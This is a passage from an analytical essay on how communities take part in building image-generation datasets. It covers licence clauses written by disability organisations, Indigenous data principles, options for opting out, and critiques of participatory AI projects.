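Smaller units don't fully solve the problem. Qadri and colleagues point out that narrowing the category from "South Asian" to "Indian" to "Dalit" still hides differences at each step, and no list of communities will ever be complete. It may work better to choose the unit according to the subject. A country is a sensible unit for road signs and school uniforms, but often too large for food. One Nigerian evaluator rejected the breakfast pictures because none showed a typical Igbo breakfast. Projects can also record where their raters live and which groups they belong to, so others can see who is missing.

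### What three organisations wrote into their licences

Once a dataset is public, other people decide how to use it. Choksi and colleagues studied whether a licence could give the three disability organisations some say in those decisions. Each lead gave an interview of about 90 minutes, attended a webinar on copyright and then filled in a worksheet with a researcher's help.

The worksheet started from two standard Creative Commons licences. CC0 lets anyone use the data for anything, while CC BY-SA requires users to give credit and to release adapted versions under the same terms. All three leads chose CC BY-SA and added their own clauses. The table lists the main ones.

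| Organisation | Uses it wanted to allow | Uses it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | AI training and testing, accessibility, inclusive representation | Modifying the images, defamation, pornography, surveillance |
| Short stature, Kenya | Media, research, education, AI development | Pornography, surveillance, stigmatising content, profiling, re-identifying people |
| Dwarfism, United States | Fair inclusion in pictures of disability and diversity | Media, for-profit organisations, drug companies, entertainment such as wrestling and circuses |

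The clauses reflect each group's past experience. People had turned pictures of disabled Kenyans into memes, and the vision group's lead was especially worried about photographs of children on social media. The American organisation had long refused requests to use its materials to market treatments for dwarfism, and its licence states that "we do not wish to be altered or changed". A researcher writing a general list of harmful uses would probably have included pornography and surveillance, but might easily have missed medical research.

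Some of these clauses contradict the licence they are attached to. CC BY-SA allows modification and commercial use, but the Kenyan vision group forbids modification and the American group forbids use by for-profit organisations. A user who sees only the licence's name will misunderstand the terms. The vision group allows training, but its ban on modification is hard to apply there. Developers routinely crop or extend photographs to make them square, and the published clauses leave unclear whether that counts as modification.

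The American clause, read literally, would keep the library out of nearly every commercial image generator, including Microsoft's, even though Microsoft researchers ran the project. The organisation could still make a separate agreement with a company it trusts.

The leads doubted that users would obey the terms. The vision group's lead asked whether they were "just suggestions" and whether the organisation or Hugging Face, the platform that hosts the data, would have to check compliance. The American lead was somewhat reassured by the thought that people on Hugging Face already know about licences, but people who know about a licence may still ignore it. Breaches would also be hard to detect, because it is difficult to tell which 400 photographs a finished model learned from unless it copies them. A small charity in Nairobi may also be unable to afford to sue a company abroad.

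Choksi and colleagues accept most of this. They defend licences as a tool small organisations can use now, whereas a data trust, in which a trustee holds data for a group, needs lawyers and money. Hugging Face also lets the organisations control who downloads their libraries. This may protect the organisations more than the licence does, because they can turn someone away before that person has the photographs.

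### Asking permission first

Indigenous groups have argued for more control than a public licence gives. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They respond to the open-data movement, which mainly aims to make data easy to find and reuse. Under CARE, the people described by the data should also benefit from it and keep authority over it after collection. The principles have force only when a funder, archive or developer adopts them.

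Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wrote a licence based on similar ideas for its language data and tools. The Kaitiakitanga licence is named after the Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku regards itself as the caretaker of the data rather than the owner, and anyone who wants to use the data has to ask permission. CC BY-SA, by contrast, gives everyone permission in advance as long as they meet its conditions.

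The American lead wanted something closer to Te Hiku's approach. While filling in the worksheet, she explored whether her organisation could require its explicit permission before anyone got the photographs. Someone would then have to read the requests and judge the people making them, and a developer who doesn't want to wait may just use worse pictures from the web. Requiring permission is probably still worthwhile for a library of 400 photographs that shows children's faces, but probably not for a million pictures of street food.

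### Refusing to supply images

A group can also decide not to take part. In workshops run by Kiden and colleagues, one participant suggested that a model should sometimes decline a request and explain that it isn't allowed to generate anything about the community. The researchers saw this as an option for small communities that don't want their information used in training.

Participants in Qadri and colleagues' study gave two reasons for refusing. A participant from Pakistan wondered whether "it's better to just opt out", because so much media already exists that a few new images could never make a model fair. Another, from India, was discussing kalamkari, a traditional style of textile that the models had failed to produce. This participant argued that as mass-produced versions of traditional art become easier to get, they increasingly push aside the people who practise it, which would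 imply that kalamkari makers benefit from the models' failure.

The second argument is stronger because better images could directly harm people who make a living from a craft. It doesn't apply everywhere, though. Ulos weavers in Sumatra, for example, might gain from a tool that suggests new motifs, if they control it. The first argument is weaker because fine-tuning can change what a model draws with a few hundred images, which don't have to outweigh the whole web.

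A group's refusal to take part also protects it only partly. Crawlers can still collect whatever is already online, and the model will still depict the group, perhaps badly. Blocking the group's name would prevent most of these pictures, including those that members want to make. For the Rohingya participant who tried almost every platform and never got a recognisable picture, a block would be less misleading than a wrong image but no more useful. Someone would also have to request the block on everyone's behalf, which again raises the question of who can speak for the group.

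### Can participation change the decision?

Critics of participation argue that inviting people into a project can make it look fair without giving them any power over it. Qadri and colleagues cite this literature and agree that adding new people to an unequal system won't transform it. For example, a company might decide to build an image generator, choose the training data and set the launch date, then ask a community to rate the results. It could later advertise that the community had been involved. One of Kiden and colleagues' participants, from Kenya, similarly said that engagement isn't meaningful if developers consider people's needs only afterwards.

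The Community Libraries are open to some of this criticism. In their contracts, the organisations agreed to produce 400 photographs and make the dataset open. The licence sessions came later, so the leads were choosing how to share photographs that their organisations had already agreed to share. The worksheet also offered only two base licences, both of which allow commercial use.

In the work on Community Scorers, the researchers reply that participation means having authority over how to frame the problem, and that rating images on researchers' scales wouldn't qualify. This is one reason they let the leads give a single overall rating, based on whatever mattered to them. Qadri and colleagues call their study "community-centered" instead of participatory because the researchers chose which images people saw. They hope to plan future research together with communities.

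Kiden and colleagues make a more pragmatic case for studying image models. Some of them think the models' risks outweigh the benefits, but the public already uses the models, so staying away wouldn't prevent the harm.

These replies are convincing to the extent that participants changed what the developers did. By that standard, the libraries do fairly well. A Kenyan lead added blind farmers to a list that had left them out, and the American organisation banned for-profit companies from using its photographs, even though Microsoft runs the project. That ban will be seriously tested if Microsoft wants to train a product on the library.

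CRAFT and Fanar offer less opportunity to challenge their decisions. The published account of CRAFT describes no way for an Uzbek or a Tatar to challenge what counts as Russian. Fanar's developers use prompts and feedback from users, but people who dislike how it depicts modest dress may switch to another model, so their complaints never reach the team. A project could make this clearer from the start by publishing a list of the decisions that participants can reverse, including whether to release the dataset.
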